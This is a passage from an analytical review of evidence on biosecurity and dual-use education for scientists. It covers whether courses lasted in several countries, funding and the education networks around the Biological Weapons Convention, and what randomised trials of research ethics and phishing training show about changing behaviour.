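Earlier surveys and interviews that Greene and colleagues cite suggest that many life scientists feel apathetic about laboratory safety and fail to report accidents. Many regard biosafety as an unavoidable burden that competes with their research and the pressure to publish. Yet an accident ought to be easier to report than the possible misuse of a result, because a technician who pricks herself with a contaminated needle knows that something has happened, and her university probably employs someone to take the report.

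Accidents are also the risk on which the scientists in the 2022 survey had received by far the most training, yet accidents are still under-reported. This suggests that a course on misuse would not produce many reports merely by teaching people to recognise a problem. It doesn't show that the accident training is useless, since people might report even less without it.

Accident counts are more common than reports of misuse, but they depend heavily on what the rules require. Institutions must currently report significant accidents in research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). A draft policy from August 2026 would extend the rules to biohazards in general and require a report of any incident at the two highest levels of containment. NIH also promises less red tape for low-risk research in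 its *Request for Comment* (2026). If NIH adopts the draft, the number of reports could change sharply without any change in how careful people are. A university that started a new course in the same year could easily mistake the effect of the new rules for an effect of the course.

Greene and colleagues gave everyone who took their survey a link for reporting safety concerns to the university. Organisers of a training trial could give trained and untrained groups separate links and count the genuine concerns reported through each. This would cost almost nothing and would measure behaviour, though the trial would need many participants to collect enough reports.

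### What teachers noticed, and the supervisor's power

Some of the teachers Mancini interviewed reported that students behaved differently, asking how to dispose of laboratory waste or raising risks themselves. These accounts are better evidence than a satisfaction score, because the students acted without a questionnaire prompting them.

These accounts are still weak evidence that biosecurity training leads to reporting. Waste disposal is mainly a biosafety issue rather than a biosecurity one. Teachers are also more likely to remember a student who asked a good question than those who didn't, and they hope their course has worked. Raising a doubt about a supervisor's project may also be much riskier than asking a friendly lecturer a question.

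The interviews raised this problem too, since a junior scientist may lack the power to contradict a supervisor. Leila, the hypothetical doctoral student with the opiate-making yeast, depends on her supervisor for her salary, her next reference and her place on the paper. If he tells her that the strain is harmless and the deadline is Friday, she may well drop the matter, even if she did well on the course. Nobody could tell from the university's records whether she had missed the risk or had seen it and kept quiet. Graduate students showed the same reluctance in Rappert's role-play.

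The new US policy does little to change this. It makes the lead researcher responsible for assessing the project and notifying the funder, which is reasonable because that person knows the work best and controls it. But it adds no protection for a junior colleague who thinks the lead researcher is wrong, although general whistleblower laws may cover some cases. Under the Dutch code, institutions are at least supposed to protect such people. German guidelines also give the ethics committees a role in mediating disagreements between researchers, so a student who knows about the committee can turn to someone other than her supervisor.

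Teaching only students may therefore help more people recognise problems without leading to many more reports. It would make sense to train supervisors as well, and to have them tell their groups that they want to hear about concerns and whom to approach if a concern is about the supervisor.

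## Whether the teaching and its effects lasted

Leila, the hypothetical doctoral student, faced her dual-use problem 14 months after her seminar. A real scientist may not face one for ten years, and the training will help only if she still remembers it. Someone also has to keep teaching the students who arrive after her. Few organisers seem to have checked what trainees remembered even a year later. There is better evidence about whether the courses continued. Some became part of a degree, while others depended on one grant or one enthusiastic lecturer.

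### Trainees months or years later

The African Center for Integrated Laboratory Training in Johannesburg taught a five-day biosafety course 20 times between 2008 and 2014, with biosecurity as one of its 14 topics. In 2015 evaluators wrote to everyone who had taken it. They received 108 replies and analysed 81, excluding people who did not work directly with a laboratory. These are the trainees mentioned earlier who reported a large improvement in their laboratories' safety practices.

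*Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* didn't test whether the training's effects lasted up to seven years. Respondents recalled their practices from six months before and six months after their course, so someone trained in early 2008 was describing late 2008 from memory, about seven years later. The evaluators also counted "not applicable" as a positive answer, which may have inflated the scores.

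Only one of the 81 respondents had changed jobs since the course. Laboratory staff probably move more often than that, so the survey probably missed most of the people who had moved. It can't show whether people take good habits with them to a new laboratory, which is the main question for students, since nearly all of them leave.

The replies are more useful for showing what helped trainees at work. Among the 68 trainees who knew of national safety rules, positive answers rose from 53% to 86%. Among the 13 who did not, they rose from 31% to 70%. After the course, only 43% of this smaller group's answers about support from managers were positive. The obstacles trainees reported most often were too little money and managers who didn't enforce the rules.

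The closest equivalent for training on misuse is the survey at US national laboratories, conducted about two years after the discussion sessions there. The survey can't show how much attendees had forgotten, because nobody tested them when the sessions ended.

One professor told Mancini that when the university asked students what they had done on ethics and biosecurity, they said they'd had a seminar but couldn't remember it. This is one teacher's account, with no numbers and no indication of how long after the seminar the students were asked. But the professor was an advocate of the subject and had no reason to make the teaching look less effective than it was.

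GIBACHT, a newer programme funded by the German foreign ministry, is a one-year biosecurity fellowship for public health professionals from Africa, the Middle East and Asia. *The GIBACHT fellowship* (Mertens, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme had trained 109 fellows from 26 countries, and that more than 85% of fellows clearly improved on tests given at the start and end of workshops. The programme planned to survey results at least a year after the fellowship but had not yet done so.

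Follow-ups are difficult because students graduate, their university e-mail addresses stop working, and a grant may end soon after the last seminar. But a research ethics fellowship in Jordan used its alumni lists to survey its 117 graduates four to eight years later, and more than 100 replied. People who spent months on a fellowship are probably much more willing to reply than people who attended a single two-hour seminar. Even so, organisers of short seminars could ask for personal e-mail addresses and set aside a little money for one questionnaire a year later.

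### Lecturers who went home to teach

Training lecturers should make teaching last longer, because they stay after visiting experts leave. Mancini helped run workshops that taught lecturers how to design their own biosecurity courses. Of the 72 people who filled in feedback forms at three of these workshops, 69 said they were satisfied and three were neutral. He doesn't say how many went on to teach the subject.

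Mancini quotes nine professors who had taken part in various projects, and five of them described teaching the subject to their own students afterwards. One had kept a lecture on the mousepox experiment in a master's course on cell biology and regularly asked about dual use in the exam. Another had started to teach medical students that laboratories restrict entry to keep out people with bad intentions as well as to prevent infection. He acknowledges that many other lecturers did not, or could not, do as much. The professors who gave interviews were probably among the most committed, so the rate among all the lecturers is likely to be well below five in nine.

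In one country, professors could not change a course without national accreditation, so they offered seminars outside the syllabus. Elsewhere, a professor's colleagues refused to teach ethics, or objected when told that lecturing alone was not enough.

Mancini's material includes about five cases in which universities formally adopted the teaching in their degrees. The exact number is uncertain because he kept the professors anonymous and two accounts may describe the same university. The clearest case is Quaid-i-Azam University in Pakistan, which introduced a compulsory three-credit course in bioethics and dual-use education for master's students in biotechnology, and an optional one in biosafety and biosecurity. One professor helped set up a master's degree in biosafety and biosecurity, and colleagues at many universities in the same country added accredited modules when the government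 reformed its degrees.

The other cases are weaker evidence that the workshops worked. One university had already decided to create a course on biological risks before its lecturers were trained, although the workshop helped them write the material. Another named its new course "biorisk" so that it could cover both biosafety and biosecurity, but still taught mainly biosafety.

### The institutes on responsible science

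The US National Academies kept a fuller record of what lecturers did next. In September 2012, 28 academics from Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Libya and Yemen attended an institute in Jordan on responsible science and how to teach it. They spent about 50 hours on case studies, role play and other active methods. The US State Department paid for the institute, partly because it wanted universities abroad to teach about dual-use research (Clements, Connell and colleagues, 2013, *Engaging Actively with Issues in the Responsible Conduct of Science*).

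Applicants had to use some of the material in their teaching the following semester. Twenty-three of the 28 applied, alone or in teams, for $1,500 grants to help them do this, and the organisers funded eight projects. The National Research Council's *Developing Capacities for Teaching Responsible Science in the MENA Region* (2013) describes these eight and a ninth that went ahead without a grant.

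Only one of the nine listed dual-use research among its topics. It was a one-day workshop for 26 researchers and doctoral students at a biotechnology centre in Algeria. Most of the others taught authorship, plagiarism, mentoring or laboratory safety, and reached several hundred people in total. A lecturer in Egypt used the institute's teaching methods for a nursing course on staffing and scheduling.

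The lecturers had a good reason to choose other topics. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Insights, and Realities*, participants told the organisers that many scientists in the region lacked basic equipment and reliable internet, so their research seldom reached the level at which dual use becomes a concern. For these scientists, a lesson on plagiarism was probably more useful. But a funder that counted "projects completed" would have greatly overestimated how much biosecurity teaching it had funded.

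The follow-up was short. Three weeks after the institute, 26 of the 28 participants answered a survey, and more than 80% rated the sessions as very good or excellent. The response rate was unusually high, which may be because the survey invitation came with the grant application form. Seven months after the institute, nine participants, including seven who had received grants, attended a reunion. Every funded project had some support from its university and a plan to continue. These plans are weak evidence that the projects survived, and lecturers whose projects had failed had less reason to attend.

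The organisers repeated the model in Malaysia in August 2013, covering fewer cases in more depth because participants in Jordan had found the programme crowded. Forty scientists from five countries attended another institute in Trieste, according to TWAS's *Training bioscience leaders for Middle East, North Africa*. Those with grants met again nine months later, in February 2015, according to Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Reunion Meeting of the 2nd MENA Educational Institute on Responsible Science*.

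There are some signs of a longer effect. *Conference to Promote Safe and Secure Science in the Middle East/North Africa* (2018) reports that the Academy of Sciences Malaysia, which helped organise the 2013 institute, launched a national teaching module on responsible research at that conference in February 2018. The institute may have contributed, but an academy interested enough to host it might have written the module anyway. Halima Benbouza, one of the team behind the Algerian workshop, was on the oversight board of an international biosecurity education network in 2025.

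### Obligations to teach others

Several programmes now expect trainees to train others. GIBACHT fellows write a case study and must teach with it at home within six months. Mertens and colleagues say many have done so, but there is no count, and fellows report on their own teaching. In Pakistan, the national biosafety association has trained laboratory professionals in three stages since 2014 and expects each of them to train at least seven others, according to *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System*. If all 60 people in the first stage met this target, they would train at least 420 more, but the number would be far lower if only a few did.

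Such an obligation can work. *From trainees to trainers to instructors* describes a programme in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, in which 22 Australian trainers agreed to teach a minimum number of workshops. All 22 met that minimum, and the group taught almost 1,000 people over five years. But they had a national programme to teach in, and many scientists want to learn bioinformatics because they need it for their own research, whereas a biosecurity lecturer usually has to find time in the syllabus and an audience.

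### Programmes in four countries

| Programme | Who organised or paid for it | Who had to take it | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: courses at Quaid-i-Azam University | The university, after several outside projects | Biotechnology master's students took one course; the other was optional | In place by 2014; related seminars continued until 2016 |
| South Africa: regional biosafety course | The US government and South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service | Nobody; countries chose whom to send | The centre's courses ended in 2016 |
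| Kenya: bachelor's degree in biosafety and biosecurity | Masinde Muliro University and an international federation of biosafety associations | Students who chose the degree | Launched in May 2024 |
| United States: research ethics training | Universities, as a condition of federal grants | Students and trainees on many grants | Yearly training on the new dual-use rules due to start by January 2027 |

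The Kenyan degree is too new for anyone to know whether it will last. Mancini finished his thesis in 2016, so it can't show whether the Pakistani courses continued over the following decade.

In the United States, nineteen years passed between the advisory board's proposal for compulsory education on dual-use research and the 2026 policy that required yearly training. Research ethics courses were the obvious place for the subject in the meantime, but the nine topics that the National Institutes of Health suggested for them in 2009 did not include dual use. Teachers could still have covered it under "the scientist as a responsible member of society", though the 2022 survey by Greene and colleagues suggests that few did.

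### What helped courses survive

Formal credit helps because a course in the syllabus doesn't depend on someone volunteering to teach it each year. One professor's department wrote a goal on ethics into each of its biology courses, so that whoever took over a course would have to teach and assess ethics. The department acted after a government audit found that almost no university in the country could show that its students met the national goal on ethics. The auditors would accept exam questions as evidence, but not vague memories of a seminar.

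None of the credited courses in Mancini's thesis had closed, but several were new when he described them. Credit also doesn't guarantee that a course covers biosecurity, since a teacher could meet a goal on ethics by covering plagiarism. It doesn't bring funding either. GIBACHT fellows earn ten university credits from Basel, but the programme still depends on the German government for money.

A committed local teacher can keep a subject going without outside money. Professors in Granada and at Quaid-i-Azam kept holding seminars after the projects that started them had ended. But the subject may be dropped when the teacher leaves. One professor was about to hand over a course and did not know whether a colleague would keep the part on biosecurity. Another had promoted the subject on a national committee of academics, but nobody took it up after the professor left, and it lapsed.

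Putting the subject in an existing course also helps. The cell biology professor thought students paid more attention when a dual-use problem came out of the science they were already studying than when they met it in a separate course. Adding one lecture is also much easier than getting a new course approved. But one lecture is equally easy to drop, and the professor who was about to leave had also taught biosecurity as a small part of an existing course. The Swiss graduate students told Oeschger and Jenal that suitable courses don't automatically include the subject.

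A permanent institution does not guarantee that teaching will last either. The Johannesburg centre had a local partner, the support of a large American health programme and a course it had taught 20 times, yet it stopped teaching in 2016. By contrast, nobody has to take the free online course that the University of Bath and Biosecure launched in 2018, but it had more than 6,000 learners by early 2024 and its organisers were still updating it. Online courses survive partly because they cost little to repeat. Ndolo, Wach and colleagues (2018) favour them for this reason in *A Curriculum-Based Approach to Teaching Biosafety Through eLearning*, after finding that one-off events reach only the people who attend and that many trainees lack the resources to teach others. However, a course can run for years without anyone finding out whether its students remember what it taught.

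Steady funding seems to matter more than any of these features, except perhaps being a compulsory part of a degree. Teachers and scientists at a workshop in Warsaw cited many worthwhile projects that had ended for lack of continued funding, according to the National Academies' *Gaps, Needs, and Potential Remedies*. Those projects had ended by 2010, before most of the projects described here began.

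### Fragmented efforts and new networks

In 2024 Kathryn Millett, Malcolm Dando and Lijun Shang concluded that biosecurity teaching was still fragmented and short-term. No central body collected results or passed on lessons, so one project could easily repeat another's mistakes. Lecturers lacked time, expertise and space in the syllabus, and some doubted the subject was necessary.

The funding figures in *Biological security education needs constant and systematic promotion* are the strongest part of its argument. Between 2017 and 2022, members of the Global Partnership, a group of donor governments working against weapons of mass destruction, spent more than $1.6 billion on 311 biological security projects. More than 80 of these provided laboratory training in biosafety and biosecurity. Only seven focused mainly on educating students or young professionals, and together they cost less than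 $4 million, about a quarter of 1% of the total.

Their claim that awareness remains low is less well supported, since it relies partly on a survey of people who ran biosecurity projects and partly on the 2018 student survey. All three also work in biosecurity education and would benefit from more spending on it.

Dando and Shang have since tried to build the missing central body. Their pilot International Biological Security Education Network, based at London Metropolitan University, opened its website in March 2024. *Implementing Biosecurity Education* (Shang, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the network had published seven newsletters, collected more than 500 contacts and helped to produce a textbook. None of these outputs shows that more students took a course. The network ran on a two-year charity grant that was about to end, and its organisers had applied for another. They hope to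 hand the network over to the small secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention between 2027 and 2029.

Official bodies already host some other schemes. At a side event in Geneva in August 2025, speakers presented the treaty secretariat's programme for young scientists, an education project at the UN's disarmament research institute and a World Health Organization course on dual-use research, according to London Met's *Biological Security Research Centre runs side event for diplomats and experts* (2025). Donors still pay for much of the training elsewhere. The Global Partnership's *SIMBA project updates April 2026* (2026) reports that Norway and the United Kingdom supported courses in Cape Town and Trieste in the winter of 2025–2026.

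A draft text of July 2025 recommended that the treaty's secretariat help to set up an official education network, which would also promote the evaluation of teaching. That December, member states still differed on how involved governments should be in education, according to CBW Events, which reports daily on the talks. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that states had agreed on most of the wider text by August 2026, but that an Italian ambassador warned the whole process could collapse without a final deal. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if the states approve a network, it will need funding, and lecturers will still have to persuade their universities to make room for the subject.

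## Controlled trials of research ethics and computer security training

Evaluators of biosecurity training have almost never compared trained scientists with similar untrained ones, but researchers in two other fields have made this kind of comparison. Some teachers of research ethics, who work with the same sort of scientists that biosecurity courses try to reach, have randomly assigned laboratories or individuals to training. Some of the effects were very large, but these trials mostly measured what people said. Employers who train staff to spot fraudulent e-mails have run much larger trials, in which computers record what each employee does when a fake one arrives. Training made little or no difference to how employees responded.

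### What research ethics courses improve

In 2009 Antes and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes across many studies, and found that ethics teaching in the sciences had modest effects. A 2017 meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues covered 66 studies and 10,069 trainees. The average effect size was 0.78 for knowledge, but only 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement.

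In the 2017 review, courses of under 8 hours did better than courses of 16 hours or more (0.61 against 0.39). Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, doubted that shorter courses were better, because the comparison had combined all kinds of learning and the short courses may mostly have tested knowledge, which is the easiest to improve. They analysed each outcome separately and kept only courses on the responsible conduct of research, which left 30 studies with 75 effect sizes.

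| Outcome | Average effect | Number of effect sizes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 28 | 1,086 |
| Judgement (justifying a decision with sound reasons) | 0.41 | 23 | 803 |
| Sensitivity (noticing an ethical problem) | 0.42 | 13 | 407 |
| Attitude | 0.46 | 6 | 184 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 5 | 121 |

Behaviour has the largest effect in the table but the weakest evidence. The estimate comes from only 121 people, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.03. The category also covers planned behaviour, moral courage and people's confidence that they could act, some of which counts as learning in the four-level scheme. For example, a student's written statement that she would speak up can count as evidence of behaviour even if she never does.

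The result for sensitivity is more useful to biosecurity trainers, because a scientist has to notice a problem before she can report it. An effect of 0.42 would lift an average person above about two-thirds of untrained people. However, people taking this kind of test know there is probably a problem to find, which isn't true of a scientist planning an ordinary experiment.

Some of these studies had no control group and instead tested the same people before and after a course, as the biosecurity projects did. Katsarov and colleagues found signs that such studies overestimate gains, especially in knowledge.

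### Which formats did better

Katsarov and colleagues divided the courses into three types. Theoretical courses gave learners no practical problems. Deliberative courses had them debate concrete cases. Practical courses also had them deal with the emotions and pressures involved. For example, a deliberative course might have the class debate what a student should do if she finds suspicious numbers in her supervisor's paper. In a practical course, each learner might have to decide what to say to the supervisor and admit what would make saying it hard.

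The practical courses had an average effect of 0.63 on judgement and 1.01 on knowledge, compared with 0.13 and 0.48 for the deliberative courses. This is a problem for biosecurity teaching, which often has scientists debate a famous case. In Rappert and Dando's mousepox seminars, for example, scientists mostly commented on the case as outsiders.

Teaching ethical guidelines had mixed results. Courses in which learners applied the guidelines did better on knowledge than courses that covered them only briefly (0.81 against 0.43). On judgement, the three courses that left guidelines out averaged 1.08, while the 16 that had learners apply them averaged 0.37. Three courses are too few to justify dropping the guidelines, but the result suggests that learners need separate exercises for knowing the guidelines and for reasoning about new cases.

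These comparisons between formats are weaker evidence than the averages in the table. Nobody assigned teachers to formats at random, and a teacher who goes to the trouble of organising a role play may be better in other ways. Katsarov and colleagues tried to allow for such differences statistically, but they chose their best models from hundreds of candidates. With only 23 effect sizes for judgement, at least one would probably have fitted well by luck. The advantage of practical courses is worth testing in a trial where the same teachers use both formats.

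### A trial in 34 laboratories

Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, recruited 34 laboratories with 184 members at the University of California, Riverside, and Scripps Research. They trained about half of the laboratories, each as a whole group that included the professor. Most ethics courses instead teach students outside the laboratory and away from their supervisors.

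Each of these laboratories had a 90-minute session on managing data and, two weeks later, an hour on deciding who counts as an author. The trainers asked the group to discuss one of its own projects rather than lecturing on right and wrong, and a volunteer from the laboratory helped to lead the discussion so that the professor would not dominate it. The trainers also demonstrated a free website for storing data and recording who did what. Three of the researchers worked for the non-profit organisation that runs the website. The control laboratories answered the same surveys but had no sessions.

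Four and a half months later, members of the trained laboratories rated discussion in their group as more respectful and ethics as more relevant to their work. They also said they better understood the reasons for having policies on authorship and data. Their odds of reporting an authorship policy were about eight times those in the control laboratories. The odds of reporting a data management policy were almost identical in the two groups, although the trainers had spent longer on that subject. Plemmons and colleagues suggest that scientists may already believe they know how to handle data.

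Whether a laboratory has a policy is less subjective than whether its discussions feel respectful, so the difference between the results for the two policies matters. Even the rise in reported authorship policies doesn't prove that anyone wrote a new one, because, as Plemmons and colleagues point out, people may have learned to call an existing habit a policy.

Assignment was only partly random. In most departments, only the first laboratory was assigned at random, and later ones alternated between the two groups. A recruiter who knew the pattern could have predicted the next assignment and tried harder to recruit some professors than others, though there is no sign that this happened. Dropout is a more definite problem, because about 65% of people in the trained laboratories answered the final survey, compared with 76% in the control group. If the people who stopped answering were those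 who found the sessions pointless, the results overstate the benefit of the training.

### One discussion in 19 laboratories

The 2020 trial left open whether better conversations changed how scientists worked. Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, looked for such a change at the University of Illinois. They held one discussion of about 90 minutes in each of 19 laboratories, with 107 participants in the study. The facilitator, who was not an expert on data, introduced data management for 15 minutes, then mostly let the group talk and offered no advice. Participants answered the same survey two or three weeks before the discussion and about four months after it.

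| What the survey measured | Effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Seeing discussion of ethics as relevant to one's work | 1.02 |
| Respectful and open discussion in the laboratory | 1.07 |
| Disagreement in the laboratory | −1.45 |
| Understanding the reasons for a data management plan | 1.57 |
| Preserving data and other materials | 1.05 |
| Knowing how the plan works in practice and feeling bound by it | 1.15 |

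These are very large effects for a 90-minute discussion. An effect of 1.57 means that the average participant scored higher than about 94% of people who had not had the discussion. In the meta-analysis by Katsarov and colleagues, the average effect on attitudes was 0.46, usually after a longer course. The last figure in the table is less certain than the others because only the 60 or so people who said their laboratory had a plan answered those questions.

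Some of the labels also overstate what the questions measured. Plemmons and colleagues describe the fifth result as laboratories being more likely to preserve their materials, but the questions measured how important or worthwhile people thought this was, not whether they did it.

### The borrowed control group

Every laboratory in the 2026 study had the discussion, so the researchers used the untrained laboratories from their earlier trial as a control group. They compared the change in scores at Illinois with the change in those laboratories, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if scores rose by 1.2 standard deviations at Illinois and by 0.2 in the control group, the estimated effect would be 1.0.

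Comparison with the control group rules out the possibility that scores rose only because people were seeing the survey for a second time, or because answers drift over a few months. But the control group answered its surveys years earlier at other institutions. If a funder had introduced strict new rules on data during the Illinois study, scores there might have risen even without the discussion, and the comparison would have made the discussion look responsible.

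The estimates closely match those of the original trial, which Plemmons and colleagues take as a sign that the comparison is sound. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations subtract the change in the same control group, so a chance fall in that group's scores would have inflated both estimates. It can't have inflated them by much, since a simple before-and-after comparison at Illinois gave similar figures.

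Low recruitment is a more serious limitation. The university invited 968 laboratory heads, of whom 51 showed interest, 36 signed up and 19 (2% of those invited) finished with their laboratories. In the earlier trial, where Riverside paid each laboratory $1,000 towards student travel, 16% of heads showed interest and 7% of laboratories finished.

Plemmons and colleagues argue that volunteers may already have had good habits and less room to improve, so other laboratories would gain more. That may be true of some volunteers, although at least two laboratory heads joined because they had no workable plan. It seems at least as likely that professors who volunteer to discuss research practice are unusually willing to listen. A university that required the discussion would mostly be holding it with people like the 917 who showed no interest.

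### Nine plans that stayed the same

Twelve laboratories also sent the researchers a data management plan, or something like one, both before and after the discussion. Nine had changed nothing, two had made small additions, and the head of the twelfth sent a quick overview of how he or she saw things there. One head had hoped the discussion would prompt the group to "do better", and others admitted before or after it that they had no formal plan.

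Plemmons and colleagues reply that a laboratory can improve its practice without writing a new document. Scientists often write these plans to satisfy a funder and then work from habits, manuals and notes. In later interviews, the head of one laboratory said the group had set up shared spreadsheets to fill in at every experiment instead of rewriting its plan. A graduate student said the plan had been fine, but "we didn't really all agree that we needed to follow it" until they talked about it.

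The plans are an imperfect test of behaviour, because the facilitator never asked anyone to rewrite one, and without plans from untrained laboratories nobody knows how many would normally change in that time. But the evidence that practice improved is also thin. The interviewers invited 54 people, 13 to 20 months after the discussion, and nine agreed. People who remembered the discussion fondly were probably more likely to accept. Plemmons and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the study to measure behaviour.

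They could have measured it with fairly little effort. Before the discussion and again a few months later, they could have picked one of the laboratory's datasets at random and asked a member who had not collected it to find it and explain what the columns mean. This test would show improvements that don't appear in a written plan, and the laboratory couldn't pass it just by having the right opinions.

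The most promising feature of the format for biosecurity is that the supervisor takes part. An assistant research scientist told interviewers that the discussion "broke some of the ice" by showing that even senior people have blind spots. A doctoral student who has heard her supervisor admit uncertainty in front of the group may find it easier to question a project later, though nobody has tested this.

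### Feedback on cases by e-mail in Botswana

*Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) tested whether practice on cases improves judgement. In 2010, 71 university staff, ethics committee members and others enrolled in a course on research with human subjects. Everyone was due to attend two seminars about three months apart and complete standard online modules in between. Half, chosen at random, also received a case by e-mail every week for six weeks, wrote an analysis and got individual comments from a teacher.

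The final test was unusually good. It included 40 questions on knowledge and five cases with a list of possible ethical issues, 15 of them real and 14 not, so a participant who saw ethical issues everywhere would do badly. The biosecurity questionnaires lacked this kind of test. On average, participants found nine of the real issues and wrongly ticked four of the others.

The group that received cases did not do detectably better or worse on either part of the test. The 19 people who completed all six cases gave about three more correct answers out of 40 than everyone else, after adjusting for earlier scores. They also ticked about one fewer false issue, though that difference was borderline.

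Barchi and colleagues conclude that completing the cases improved scores, but random assignment can't support this conclusion because participants chose whether to finish the cases they were assigned. Someone who writes six analyses in six weeks with unreliable internet access is likely to be more diligent than average and may also have read the course binder more carefully.

The trial doesn't show that the cases were useless either. Only 41 people came back for the second seminar, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect size, roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The feedback also took a lot of work, since the teachers wrote at least 20 individual e-mails about each case. A university that wanted to offer the same to a thousand doctoral students would need good evidence that it worked.

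### Phishing trials and recorded clicks

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click on a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing e-mails, and an employee who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake and how to avoid it. Trainers call this embedded training. The employer can then see whether that person clicks again the next month, so trials of this training can reach the third level of evaluation without questioning participants.

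*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind, which covered eight monthly rounds of fake e-mails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The employees were split at random into five groups of nearly 4,000. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a fake e-mail saw a training page. Each group's page had either fixed text or interactive questions, and gave either general advice or advice about that e-mail. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

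Averaged over the ten e-mails, people in the four training groups clicked about 12% of the time and the control group about 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference was too large to be due to chance, but of little practical use to a hospital, where a single click can let an attacker in. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The choice of e-mail mattered far more than the training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to holiday policy fooled 30.8%. An employer that sent the holiday message in January and the password message in December would see clicks fall by 94% without training anybody. Many earlier studies had no untrained group, so differences between e-mails could explain some of their good results.

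One reason for the small effect is that employees hardly looked at the training. In more than three-quarters of cases they spent less than a minute on the page, and in over a third they closed it immediately. They formally completed the material only 24% of the time. Another reason is that only people who clicked saw the page, so at first nine in ten members of the training groups had received no training. If, in an average month, a third of them had already seen a page, and only those people changed, their click rate would have fallen by about five percentage points, which would be a better result but still far from a solution.

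People who finished an interactive page had about 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one and did not finish. This comparison has the same problem as in Botswana, because employees chose whether to finish. Ho and colleagues argue that the training may have caused the difference, since people who finished the fixed text did no better than those who did not. But finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, while finishing the text only meant pressing a button at the bottom. Finishing the interactive version may therefore have been a better sign that someone was patient.

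### Yearly courses and reminders

The hospital's staff also had to take a general security course every year, with videos and quizzes. Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked.

This doesn't prove that the yearly course was useless, because nobody randomised it and nearly everyone had taken it at some time. Its effect could in principle last all year, but that would be surprising, because in studies that Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after a month. American universities are about to start yearly training on the new dual-use rules, and they have little reason to expect a set of slides to work better.

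Two studies with a partner company had even less favourable results for embedded training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received the training clicked more often than those who did not. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller study by the same group, training helped slightly, but no more than an e-mail warning of consequences for failing another test. The benefit may therefore have come from the reminder that phishing exists rather than from the lesson itself.

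It is still unclear why training might backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 19,341 staff at an American university over 17 rounds of fake e-mails between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one message, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, clicking once and seeing the training page still seemed to raise the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

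Hydari and colleagues suggest that people learn that clicking has no consequences. Their data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click, because everyone who clicked saw a page. The increase largely vanished after pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious message. But this comparison depends on 17 pages, and each round paired a different page with a different e-mail, so a page may seem effective because of its e-mail.

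The most encouraging results from the phishing studies are about reporting. Lain and colleagues added a button to the company's e-mail program that let staff report suspicious messages. Employees kept using it over long periods, and the extra work for the company was manageable. The reports revealed new attacks quickly, so a company doesn't need everyone to recognise an attack if a few people do and can report it with one click.

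In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026) describe the value of phishing simulations as "hotly-debated". Three experts in the paper discuss why many programmes fail to change behaviour and how to measure success better.

### Attitude scores beside recorded behaviour

The two fields report their results on different scales, but a standard formula converts one into the other. In the hospital trial, the odds of clicking in the training groups were 0.905 times those in the control group. Taking the natural logarithm of this figure and multiplying by √3 ÷ π gives an effect size:

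ln(0.905) × √3 ÷ π ≈ −0.055.

The fall in clicks therefore corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.06. The discussion in the Illinois laboratories raised the perceived relevance of ethics by a d of 1.02, more than 18 times as much.

Some of this gap comes from differences in the training. A 90-minute conversation with colleagues ought to do more than a web page that people close immediately, and most of the hospital's employees had not seen a page when the trial began. The gap therefore doesn't show that behaviour is always 18 times harder to change than opinion.

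The better evidence comes from comparing understanding with behavior within each field. In Illinois, laboratories reported a much better understanding of data plans but mostly left their own plans unchanged. In 2020, trained scientists said they understood the reasons for a data policy better, but were no more likely to say they had one. Security courses regularly improve quiz scores, but in controlled trials with real employees, their effects on clicks on phishing links were small, absent, or harmful. Each comparison has its own weakness, but in all of them training improved measured or reported understanding more than behavior.

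People also have reasons to give good answers on a survey that they don't have when they act. After a long discussion of data management, participants know what a conscientious scientist is supposed to think about it, whereas an employee hurrying through e-mail isn't trying to impress anyone. The questionnaires from biosecurity courses probably also overstate what graduates would do.

### How closely these situations resemble dual-use decisions

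| | Phishing e-mail | Data and authorship | Possible dual-use research |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it comes up | Often | Throughout most projects | Rarely, and for many scientists never |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Days or months | Weeks or months |
| Is there a clear right answer? | Nearly always | Sometimes | Often not |
| What it costs to act | Almost nothing | Time, and perhaps an argument | Perhaps a paper, or a supervisor's goodwill |
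| Can an evaluator observe the action? | Yes, automatically | Partly | Seldom |

Research ethics training resembles biosecurity training more closely than computer security training does. It involves the same people, supervisors and pressure to publish, and it also calls for judgement about cases that the rules don't quite cover. But scientists work with data every day, so they can apply a discussion of data management the next morning, whereas they can seldom apply a discussion of dual-use research so soon. Good data management also usually helps a laboratory's own research, while holding back a result mostly benefits strangers.

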